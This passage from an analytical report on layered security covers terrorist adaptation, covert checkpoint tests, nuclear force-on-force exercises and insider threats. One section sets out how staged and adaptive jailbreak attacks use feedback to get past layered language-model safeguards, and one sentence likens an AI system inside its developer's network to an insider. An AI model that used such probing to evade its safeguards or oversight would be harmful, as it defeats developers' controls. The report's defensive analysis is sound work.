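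RAND also found that adapting can be a burden. Some countermeasures took the IRA almost no resources, but others added work to every operation. One senior member, Brendan Hughes, said that technology had brought the organisation close to a standstill. According to RAND's interviewees, the extra work mattered more in Britain, where the IRA relied on small, detached cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had more people and resources. Larger bombs could overcome stronger buildings but also hurt people whose support the IRA wanted, and the Tamil Tigers rejected larger bombs for that reason. Groups could also lose skills. Some of the IRA's splinter groups went back to simpler methods even though they had inherited some of its members.

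RAND worked from public sources and interviews, so it may have missed secret defences that terrorists never beat. It also chose groups that had lasted for years, which left out those that gave up or collapsed at their first serious obstacle. The study therefore probably makes terrorists look more adaptable than they usually are.

### When attackers do not find another way

Research on ordinary crime suggests that blocking one route often shifts only some of the crime to other targets or methods. Some burglars who meet a better lock try the house next door, while others give up, at least for that night. A committed terrorist group is less likely to give up, but it may lack the ability to switch.

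Aum Shinrikyo, a committed Japanese doomsday cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Bleek had worked on the early stages of the research for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with the cult's former leaders. The head of the cult's biological programme had done doctoral research in virology. In the early 1990s the cult repeatedly sprayed what it believed were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but apparently harmed nobody.

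Deliberate defences played only a small part in this failure. Growing and handling living organisms takes practical skill that is hard to learn from books, and the cult's virologist had little experience with bacteria. Bleek thinks that if the cult had solved its first problem, several others would probably have stopped it. The technical difficulties acted as layers of defence that nobody had designed. Ordinary policing also helped a little. When police arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police did not know about. It started again in 1992.

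The cult also pursued chemical weapons, which eventually replaced the biological ones. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News' *Study*. Danzig compared such groups to someone playing Russian roulette, who may fire several blanks before a loaded chamber. The cult had switched to a weapon it could make, but probably a less deadly one than the biological weapons it had wanted.

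Nuclear weapons are similarly difficult to acquire. Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, in *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, found that large resources and even sanctuary in a friendly state did not guarantee that terrorists would acquire nuclear material, and that even sophisticated groups fell for scams.

### What decides whether an attacker adapts

The IRA adapted better than Aum's biologists, but money does not explain the difference. The IRA had years of practice with the same kinds of weapon, and usually learned quickly whether an operation had worked. RAND reports that even when the IRA's bombs stopped going off and the group could not find out why, it solved the problem by trial and error. Aum had feedback too but ignored it, spraying its product even though it had had no effect on mice. Aum's leader eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick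 to make groups like his waste their time.

Patience matters because practice and feedback take time. Al-Qaeda began planning for September 11 in the late 1990s and trained its own pilots. Aum persistently sought to cause mass death but jumped between weapons, some of them from science fiction, and seldom worked on a technical problem for long.

An attacker's attachment to a method or an aim can also limit its options. A group that needs local support cannot use every weapon it can build, and a hijacker who wants asylum cannot get it by assassinating a diplomat. Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties and symbolic targets and had members willing to die, so it could abandon the usual form of hijacking, including the bargaining.

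Most of this evidence comes from groups that attacked often and had several acceptable ways to get what they wanted, so it may be a poor guide to opponents who could cause a global catastrophe. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread aerosolised biological weapons or anthrax, Aum's and the American anthrax letters of 2001, which is far too few for the statistical methods that Enders and Sandler used. Blocking a route could work better or worse against such opponents. A group whose aim only a pandemic could achieve has few substitutes, so blocking that route might do more good than blocking one kind of hostage-taking. But the laboratory skills that Aum lacked are routine in a state weapons programme, and Danzig warned in 2011 that synthetic biology was making mass-casualty weapons easier for small groups to produce.

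Partial displacement is also less reassuring when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A former member of the British security forces told RAND that defences tend to remove the less talented attackers first and leave a hardened core. If a new defence stops nine groups out of ten, but only the tenth could have caused a catastrophe, attacks fall by 90% and the risk of catastrophe hardly changes.

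## How repeated probing wears down a series of layers

An attacker with no other route can retry the same one. How much that helps depends on what the attacker learns from each failure. A bicycle lock with three dials has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel each dial click at the right digit needs to test at most 30 positions.

### What feedback is worth

Suppose a site has three independent layers, and an attacker gets past each of them on 1 try in 10. An attacker who learns nothing from failed tries has to pass all three layers at once. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so success takes 1,000 tries on average. An attacker who can see which layer stopped each try, and can reuse whatever worked against the earlier layers, needs an average of 10 tries per layer, or 30 in total.

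Failed tries are usually dangerous for the attacker too. Let s be the probability that a try succeeds, and c the probability that a failed try leads to capture, which ends the attack. Each try then ends in success with probability s, in capture with probability (1 − s)c, and otherwise in another try. The probability of success before capture is

s / (s + (1 − s)c)

If c is 0.05, the blind attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or about 2%. The staged attacker gets past each layer with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%, and past all three with probability 0.69³, or about 33%.

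| Chance of capture after a failed try | Blind attacker succeeds | Staged attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Always, after 1,000 tries on average | Always, after 30 tries on average |
| 5% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The usual multiplication of failure probabilities gives 0.1%, which is correct only in the last row, where nobody gets a second try.

A defender facing the staged attacker in the 5% row could add a fourth layer as good as the other three, but that would lower the attacker's chance of success only from 33% to 23%. Hiding which layer stopped each attempt would turn the staged attacker into a blind one, with a 2% chance. Raising the chance of capture after each failed attempt from 5% to about 30% would lower the attacker's chance about as much. Raising it to 50% would lower the attacker's chance to 0.6%, even if the attacker could still see which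 layer stopped each attempt. In this example, the defender should improve detection or secrecy before adding another layer, although real costs could change the order.

### Hiding the layer and noticing the attempt

Companies that offer language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often protect them in layers. One filter screens the user's request, training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and another filter checks the answer. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built such a pipeline and tested it with requests for help with catastrophic misuse. Conventional attacks never got past it, but a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time. The staged attack depended on seeing which component had blocked each attempt, so the researchers advise developers to make every refusal look the same and take the same time. Their pipeline probably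 used much smaller models than companies do, so the 71% is not an estimate for any commercial system.

Hiding a layer protects less against an attacker who can practise elsewhere. When McKenzie and colleagues developed a staged attack on one system and then used it on another, it still succeeded 33% of the time. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes a similar problem with an industrial motor controller that keeps the same encryption keys for its whole working life. An attacker could buy the same controller and study it in a laboratory, or briefly tap the cables to record messages and then spend five or ten years trying keys on the recordings. Nobody at the site would see the failed attempts, so the attacker would run no risk of being caught for most of the work.

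A yes or no can be enough feedback for an attacker. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an automated attack on safeguards that reveal only whether they have flagged a request. The attack set off many flags, so defenders have a good chance of noticing it if they look for patterns across requests as well as judging each one separately. A service can also withhold the yes or no. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that returns an ordinary answer whether or not the attack has worked, so the attacker has to work out the result from the text, which a capable attacker may well manage.

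*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) uses a mathematical argument to conclude that retries and feedback remove a defence's advantage unless the service can link attempts to one another or make further attempts burdensome. Online, attempts are difficult to link, and capture often means only that the service closes an account, after which the attacker can open another. So c can be close to zero even if the service notices every failed try. The service also has to distinguish attackers from honest users whose requests look suspicious, which limits how harshly it can respond to a single failure.

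### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test runs the same list of known attacks against a defence, whatever the results. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the results, or knowledge of how the defence works, to improve the next attempt. A fixed test therefore models the opponent as a hazard that does not adapt, even though people wrote the attacks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of the 12. Results can also differ widely between two fixed lists of attacks. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers for government chatbots and simulates four of them. In one comparison, those four layers detected 70% of the attacks in scenarios that Patil had written and 47% of those in an independent set.

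Some defences survive adaptive testing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for stopping a language model from revealing secrets, using an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, this task suits a simple check, because code can search an answer for a known secret much more reliably than a filter can judge whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

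An adaptive test also shows only what one attacker, whether a program or a human test team, achieved with one budget. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the defence, but if the attack fails, a different attacker may still succeed.

### Seven safeguards measured together

The arithmetic of staged probing assumed that the layers fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, say that claims of independence are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. In experiments, different programs written for the same task had quite strongly correlated failures, though using several programs was still much more reliable on average than using one. Designers still rely on the simpler calculation that treats failures as independent. Patil explains the value of the seven layers by multiplying their failure probabilities, although the full analysis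 allows for some correlation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how safeguards for language models fail together. If two layers see the same input and fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Take two layers that each fail 10% of the time. If ρ is 0, both fail 1% of the time, as simple multiplication predicts. If ρ is 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time. If ρ is 1, both fail 10% of the time, and the extra layer adds nothing.

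Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker writes a separate prompt (the text sent to the model) for each one
- whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, which is what the formula describes
- how often an attacker gets past the whole assembled stack, which is what the defender needs to know

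Testing safeguards one at a time or in pairs does not predict how often the full stack fails, because the safeguards run in sequence and some of them change the input that later ones receive.

The main experiment put seven safeguards around a language model called Vicuna-7B and attacked it with 100 harmful requests, using an attacker that knew which defence it faced. Without safeguards, the attacker's success rate was 0.74. Most of the protection came from one safeguard, a guard model, which is a separate AI system that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. It cut the rate to 0.03. Another safeguard cut it to 0.65, and the other five made no measurable difference. On a shared set of 800 attack prompts, four of those five blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30 prompts. The fifth, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, changed the answers but hardly lowered the attacker's success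 rate.

The guard model did much worse against a second kind of attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that this attacker got past it at a rate of 0.19. The rate was about 0.22 with no safeguards at all, so the guard model gave hardly any measurable protection. The attacker's success did not come from persistence, since it tested about 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with about 720 for the first attacker.

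Because the guard model dominated the first set of results, Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the other six safeguards as a stack. The expected success rate was 0.473, based on the requests that had got past all six in separate tests, but the attacker achieved 0.573 against the stack. Multiplying the six separate rates would have given a much lower figure, about 0.14, partly because this counts the model's own refusals six times.

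The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but no pair did so measurably more than two separate runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, and this accounted for 71% of the association between safeguards in pairs that did not include the guard model. A defender might therefore gain more from making the model itself harder to misuse than from adding another kind of filter. The one available comparison is consistent with this. With no safeguards, the first attacker succeeded only about 15% of the time against Llama-2, a model with stronger safety training, but Llama-2 also refused half of the harmless requests.

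Adding layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. Based on separate tests of the seven safeguards on Vicuna, a defender would have expected the stack to refuse 60% of these requests. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 out of 100 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Few people would use a chatbot that refused so often. Testing the safeguards separately therefore made the stack look both safer and more useful than it was.

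Both models date from 2023 and are much smaller than today's leading systems, and each attack was a single message, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current commercial safeguards. Testing the assembled stack against several kinds of attacker is worthwhile whatever the rates, because any safeguards can interact and any attacker can have a blind spot.

### When probing does not help

The last row of the table covers an attacker who gets only one try. In that case, multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works if the layers are independent, but the defender may not know those probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is almost no basis for forecasting one-off attacks by hostile governments statistically. An attacker with only one try may also have prepared without attacking anything, as al-Qaeda's agents did when they took surveillance flights before September 11.

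Expensive attempts have a similar effect, because the attacker runs out of money or patience instead of being caught. Gashi and colleagues measure a defence by the number of attempts needed to defeat it, and note that raising this number may make attackers give up or choose another target. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reliable way of getting each of four leading language models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was $58 for the least secure model. The testers found no such method for the two most secure models, and estimate that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

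AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar improvement. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but experts needed 40 times as long to get help with biological misuse from one model as from another released six months earlier. It took minutes with the earlier model and several hours with the later one, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

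Costs like these will discourage many casual attackers. They would have been a minor expense for Aum Shinrikyo, which had millions of dollars, and they matter even less to a state. An attacker who finds a method can also share it, so others get it free. An attacker who cannot afford to break the strongest model can try a weaker one, so the lowest cost of breaking any model capable enough for the attack matters more than the average cost.

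Defenders can also change the layers between tries. The staged attacker needs only 30 tries on average because a method that has beaten a layer once keeps working. If the defender changes all three layers after every failed try, knowing which layer stopped the last attempt is useless, and the average goes back up to 1,000. Even changing them only after every ten tries raises the average to about 140.

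*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested, on a small scale, a detector that becomes stricter after repeated near misses from the same source. The detector normally blocked requests that scored 0.7 or more for suspiciousness. After ten requests that scored 0.65, it blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. All eleven came from one source, so an attacker who spread them over several accounts might have avoided the block.

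Many layers cannot change this quickly. The motor controller keeps its keys for years, and a government cannot replace a vaccine stockpile every time somebody studies it. A hole in such a layer stays useful until the defender finds and repairs it, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until then.

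## What covert tests and mock attacks show about layered security

Defenders can test their own sites to find weaknesses before an attacker does. In a covert test, authorised testers give staff no warning and try to get past a defence, usually a single layer such as a checkpoint. In a force-on-force exercise, a team playing armed attackers attacks a guarded site to test its whole protective plan.

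Covert tests show what staff do on an ordinary day, but the testers usually stop once they get past the layer being tested, so nobody learns whether the next layer would have stopped them. Force-on-force exercises show whether fences, alarms and guards work together, but they are a poor test of alertness because the guards know an attack is coming.

### Airport checkpoints

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of about 96%. After another round of tests in 2017, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%. Both figures came from leaks, because DHS classifies the results. Outsiders cannot tell whether the screeners had improved or the tests were easier without knowing how many tests there were in 2017 and what the testers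 carried.

*Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran and used its own covert tests. Two TSA offices tested the checkpoints. One based its scenarios on TSA's assessment of current threats. The other relied largely on its officials' judgement and could not ensure that its results were reliable. GAO checked those results by comparing the detection rates that airport staff and headquarters staff had recorded for the same tests, about 12,000 from 2017 and 3,600 from early 2018. The public version of the report leaves out the rates.

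The TSA was also slow to act on what it found. In 2015 it set up a process for fixing weaknesses that affected the whole system, and its inspectors submitted nine that they had found through covert tests. By September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them. In some cases it took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. An attacker who found the same weakness could have used it throughout that time. Secrecy probably helped by keeping attackers from learning the results, but it also made the delay harder for the public to notice.

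### Guards at public buildings

More detailed results are available for federal buildings, where the Federal Protective Service, another part of DHS, oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors. GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025) describes 27 covert tests at 14 buildings, with preliminary results from 2024. Investigators carried in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and the guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 70%. But guards also found about half the items in the service's own 488 usable tests from 2020 to 2023, so the true rate for items of this kind is probably close to half.

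The service had learned little from its tests. Staff recorded similar outcomes as a pass in one case and a fail in another. They gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80% of cases, even where their own descriptions pointed to faulty equipment or a poor second search. In James Reason's terms, they recorded active failures and missed the latent conditions behind them.

Since 2022, every region has taken its test items from a standard kit. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also makes the tests more like the fixed lists of attacks that make some AI safeguards look strong. Guards can learn to spot the items in the kit, and an attacker can bring something that isn't in it.

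Staff at medical facilities for military veterans did even worse. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), an audit that ran from December 2024 to April 2026, investigators carried a multi-tool in a backpack into 30 facilities. Its blade was longer than federal law allows, but nobody detected it at any of the facilities.

A run of 30 misses does not prove that the detection rate is zero. If staff detect the weapon with probability p each time, independently, they miss it in all 30 tests with probability (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 0.05, the usual threshold, gives

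p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9.5%. Even this limit applies only to facilities like the ones tested. GAO chose them to vary in size, location and other features, not at random, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has more than 1,300.

The calculation also treats the 30 facilities as alike, but 28 of them had no metal detector. Of the other two, one was not using its detector, and at the other the alarm went off but nobody questioned or searched the investigator. So the tests mostly showed that a layer was missing, and they provide very little evidence about how well metal detectors work in hospitals. Neither the department nor the federal security standard requires detectors, and some managers told GAO that they would slow visitors down or make the facilities less welcoming.

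Investigators also tried to enter staff offices, treatment rooms and other non-public areas at 16 of the facilities, and got in unchallenged at eight. Locked doors kept them out at five, and staff stopped and questioned them at two. Locked doors may have done better because they don't depend on anyone noticing the intruder, but the investigators made these attempts as opportunities arose, which limits the comparison.

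### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run force-on-force exercises at nuclear power plants since 1991. Each plant must be able to defeat an assumed attacker, called its design basis threat. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, defines this threat as a set of adversary characteristics, equipment, attack mechanisms and tactics. Power plants must defend against sabotage that could release radiation. Two fuel facilities that hold highly enriched uranium must also be able to prevent its theft.

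An exercise takes weeks to prepare. NRC inspectors tour the site, study the number and positions of its defenders, and rehearse attacks on a model of the plant. They write scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from US special operations personnel. The mock attackers then plan and rehearse, while plant staff can object to anything they consider unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. During the exercise, the attackers use laser equipment and blanks, and a separate shift of guards protects the plant. The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel.

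A mock attack models an adaptive adversary more closely than a covert test in which someone carries a knife through a checkpoint, because its planners have studied the defences and chosen a route. They probably know more about the site than most outsiders could learn, but they can't use more force than the design basis threat allows.

The early results were poor. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 57 of the 68 plants then operating had been tested by 1998, and that 27 of those tested (47%) failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Edwin Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC, directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. According to Lyman, the NRC ended the programme that summer under pressure from the industry,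 then restarted it after staff took their objections to the press.

After September 11, the NRC assumed a larger attacking force and began holding exercises every three years instead of every eight. In 2025 it held 33 exercises at 18 sites, including one fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In the marginal exercise, the attackers "destroyed" part of the target set, but the guards kept them from destroying all of it. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

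The old figure, 27 of 57, is a share of plants, while the new one, 2 of 33, is a share of exercises. If the two failures in 2025 were at different sites, 11% of the sites had a failure. Performance has still clearly improved, and Lyman agrees. The improvement may be larger than the change in these figures, because plants now face a stronger assumed attacker.

A pass still means only that the guards beat the attacker the regulator described. Lyman points out that the NRC has never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones, so a plant can pass an exercise without any defence against either. Real attackers can choose a method because the defences don't cover it, as the September 11 hijackers apparently did with their short knives.

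### Exercises run by the plants

In April 2026, the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency will stop running the exercises when the current three-year cycle ends in 2028 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Until then, plants will have a larger part in writing the scenarios, and the NRC will describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After that, the NRC will observe a single exercise that the plant conducts.

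Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that plants know their own buildings better than the NRC does, so involving them will make scenarios more realistic. He said that the NRC will still choose the target, and that dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective" should end a win-or-lose mentality on both sides. Cost was another reason for the change. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), the revised security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources of the old ones.

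The argument about labels has some merit. A plant that expects a public failure has a reason to dispute every detail of the scenario, and simulations and time-outs can distort the result. NRC staff also hoped that plants with more say might try conditions the exercises had not usually covered.

Critics see a conflict of interest. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the new exercises to professional wrestling, with plant managers staging the event while the NRC passively watches. The NRC told Gardner (2026), reporting for Reuters, that such conflicts are much less of a concern now that the exercises are for training rather than pass or fail. The change removes one motive for staging an easy exercise, but plant managers still have another, because a hard exercise may reveal weaknesses that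 cost money to fix.

Federal law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations, including force-on-force exercises, at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Lyman considers the change legally dubious, but the law lets the NRC decide which mitigation is necessary, so the outcome of a legal challenge is hard to predict.

According to a background paper by NRC staff, the NRC has until now guarded against such conflicts by using independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment and scenarios that it writes itself. The plant-run exercises that inspectors already observe use none of these. The attackers were never fully independent, because the industry's trade association manages one of the two existing teams and two companies that own nuclear plants manage the other, although NRC inspectors and special operations advisers oversee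 both.

In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the commissioners' staff proposed two NRC exercises at each inspection, because a single one may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners chose one, so a plant could do well in it and still have a weak route on the other side of the site.

King also describes two changes that the staff planned to make regardless. The industry is developing a scoring system that will limit how many features of the design basis threat a scenario can combine, with a focus on the most probable ones. Inspectors will also stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages across the security boundary), which other inspections are supposed to cover. Both changes may make the exercises more realistic, but they treat the attacker's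 choice of tactics as a matter of fixed probabilities, and an attacker has no reason to avoid an opening just because it is hard to include in an exercise.

The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if plants' performance declines. That may be difficult because, without formal outcomes, the NRC will no longer have annual counts of failed exercises to report to Congress. According to the background paper, exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several rounds.

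### From one layer to the whole system

Even if a checkpoint misses 96% of test weapons, attackers still have to get past other layers of security to attack an airliner. In *A risk and cost-benefit assessment of United States aviation security measures* (2008), the engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller tried to estimate what each layer contributes. They assumed that post-2001 security as a whole saves about 300 lives a year and attributed half of that benefit to measures before boarding. They split the rest equally between resistance by passengers and crew, reinforced cockpit doors, and air marshals, then cut the marshals' share by 90% because marshals travel on only about 10% of flights.

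| Measure | Share of risk reduction | Lives saved per year | Annual cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | 16.67% | 50 | $40 million | $800,000 |
| Air marshals | 1.67% | 5 | $900 million | $180 million |

The equal split is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Air marshals would match the doors' cost per life saved only if they were 225 times as effective as Stewart and Mueller assumed.

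Stewart and Mueller's *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (2013) calculates how likely an attack must be for a security measure to pay for itself, so measures can be compared without forecasting terrorism. If a measure costs C a year and removes a share r of the risk from an attack that would cause losses L, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of an otherwise successful attack is above C / (rL). For a second barrier that protects the cockpit while its door is open, the threshold was 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. For air marshals, it was more than two attacks a year.

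The security technologist Bruce Schneier has long argued that only two changes since September 11 have made flying much safer: reinforced cockpit doors, and passengers who know they may have to fight back. Neither depends on a screener recognising a weapon, so both still work against a hijacker who has smuggled in a new kind of weapon. The two also depend on each other, because a reinforced door is of little use if the crew has orders to cooperate with hijackers, as crews did before September 11.

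Cockpit doors don't protect against bombs, however, and passengers can stop a bomber only if they notice in time. An attacker who can no longer reach the cockpit may turn to explosives, which would make the checkpoint more important. Stewart and Mueller's 2013 thresholds concern a repeat of September 11, so they don't account for a switch to explosives.

Even a weak checkpoint can be a serious obstacle to a team. If screeners have a 0.2 chance of catching each carrier, as the 2017 figure suggests, and each detection is independent, all five members of a team get through with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At the 2015 detection rate, that probability is about 80%. Assuming independence favours the defenders, because a team that has found one good hiding place will probably all use it.

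Covert tests also measure only what happens once somebody tries an attack, so they miss deterrence. Real attackers risk prison if a screener catches them, and some will stay away for that reason. In *Why are we spending $7 billion on TSA?* (2015), Schneier wrote that a 95% failure rate is too high but 20% would be good enough, since even a moderate chance of arrest would deter most plotters. Attackers may also overestimate a defence. According to Lyman's account of the 9/11 Commission's findings, al-Qaeda considered striking a nuclear plant near New York and decided against it partly because the plotters wrongly thought the airspace was protected.

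Guards can also be useful in ways that a smuggling test doesn't measure. The building guards who found about half of the test items also stopped three armed attacks between 2019 and 2022, according to GAO. From 2020 to 2023 they found more than 750,000 prohibited items. If they missed about half of the real items too, a similar number got in, although most of the people carrying them were presumably not planning to hurt anyone.

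However, even a checkpoint that passes every test can't stop an attacker who doesn't go through it. A watchdog found that some airport workers received security badges before the TSA had finished checking their backgrounds (Newhouse, 2026).

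## Insiders who know the defences

An airport worker may be able to reach the planes without going through the passenger checkpoint. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, Atlanta's airport began screening its workers in August 2015 in response to a gun-running scheme involving a baggage handler.

Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. A list of thefts leaves out failed attempts, so outsiders may still try more often than insiders.

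### How many of five layers are left

The IAEA's security recommendations name three advantages that insiders have: access, authority and knowledge. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan’s Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, adds the trust of their colleagues.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous pathogen behind five layers: a fence, an identity check at the gate, a locked laboratory door, an alarm on the freezer, and guards who search people on the way out. Each layer independently stops an outsider nine times out of ten, so the chance of getting through all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The table gives invented but plausible figures for people who start with more knowledge or access than an outsider.

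| Attacker | Layers left | Probability of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 5 | 0.00001 |
| Former employee who knows the weak points, so that each layer fails 30% of the time | 5, all weaker | 0.0024 |
| Office worker with a badge for the site | 3 | 0.001 |
| Scientist with a key to the laboratory | 2 | 0.01 |
| Scientist who can also switch off the alarm | 1 | 0.1 |
| The same scientist, if the guards' trust makes their search fail half the time | 1, weaker | 0.5 |

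The trusted scientist is 50,000 times as likely to succeed as the outsider, so outsiders would have to try more than 50,000 times as often to be the greater danger. A second fence would cut the outsider's chance to one in a million but leave the scientist's unchanged.

Insiders who already know the defences can avoid the work and danger of probing them. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s, staff had to pass two radiation monitors on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off. Anyone working there who planned a theft would have known to choose a Thursday. Insiders can also pass their knowledge to outsiders. In 2007, armed intruders got through a 10,000-volt fence at South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site and disabled its intrusion alarms. According to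 Bunn, officials there believe that insiders had given them information.

Access also gives an insider time. Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992 by taking small amounts over several months. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI analyst who spied for Russia, could search the FBI's database for signs that he was under investigation. An AI system that runs code inside its developer's network could have similar advantages.

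### More guards, more possible insiders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could backfire, and gave three reasons in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Ghaffarzadegan explains and tests these reasons in *How a System Backfires*.

Redundancy can introduce a common-mode error, a single fault that makes every component fail. Sagan points out that an extra engine on an aircraft provides a backup but also adds a chance of a fire that brings down the whole plane. Similarly, each extra guard adds a chance of an insider who could compromise the whole guard force.

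If each of N guards is a willing insider with probability q, independently of the others, the probability that there is at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N

With q = 0.001, the probability that at least one guard turns is about 1% for 10 guards, 5% for 50 and 10% for 100. The probability also grows with time. If q is the probability that a guard turns in any one year, 50 guards over 20 years amount to 1,000 guard-years, and the probability rises to 63%. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider incidents are unlikely on any given day but highly probable over time. Nobody knows q for a real site. The formula applies to everyone with access, including scientists and cleaners.

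Two bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, in October 1984. That June, Gandhi had ordered an operation against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. After death threats, officials added security staff at the prime minister's residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Both killers were Sikhs. One had served for years and was a personal favourite, and the other had joined recently. Some officials had suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but Gandhi refused to remove guards for being Sikh, which would also have meant distrusting many loyal ones.

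Sagan's second reason is social shirking, in which people take less care because they think others will do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) recalls that NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because the system seems safer. For example, a government with more guards may open more dangerous facilities. Norman adds that conscientious workers will get around a security rule that hinders their work, by propping open a locked door or writing down a password.

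### How strong the effects are

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy analyst at Harvard who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, agreed that adding guards is not like adding spare parts. But his *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) argues that Sagan had shown only that extra guards might reduce security. Whether they do depends on how strong the effects are, and there was no public data on that.

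Sagan's illustration of shirking assumes that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard lowers it by 15%, or 5%, of its remaining value. The table treats each guard as a separate chance to stop the attack.

| Guards | Each extra guard costs the others 15 points | Each costs the others 15% | Each costs the others 5% |
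|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
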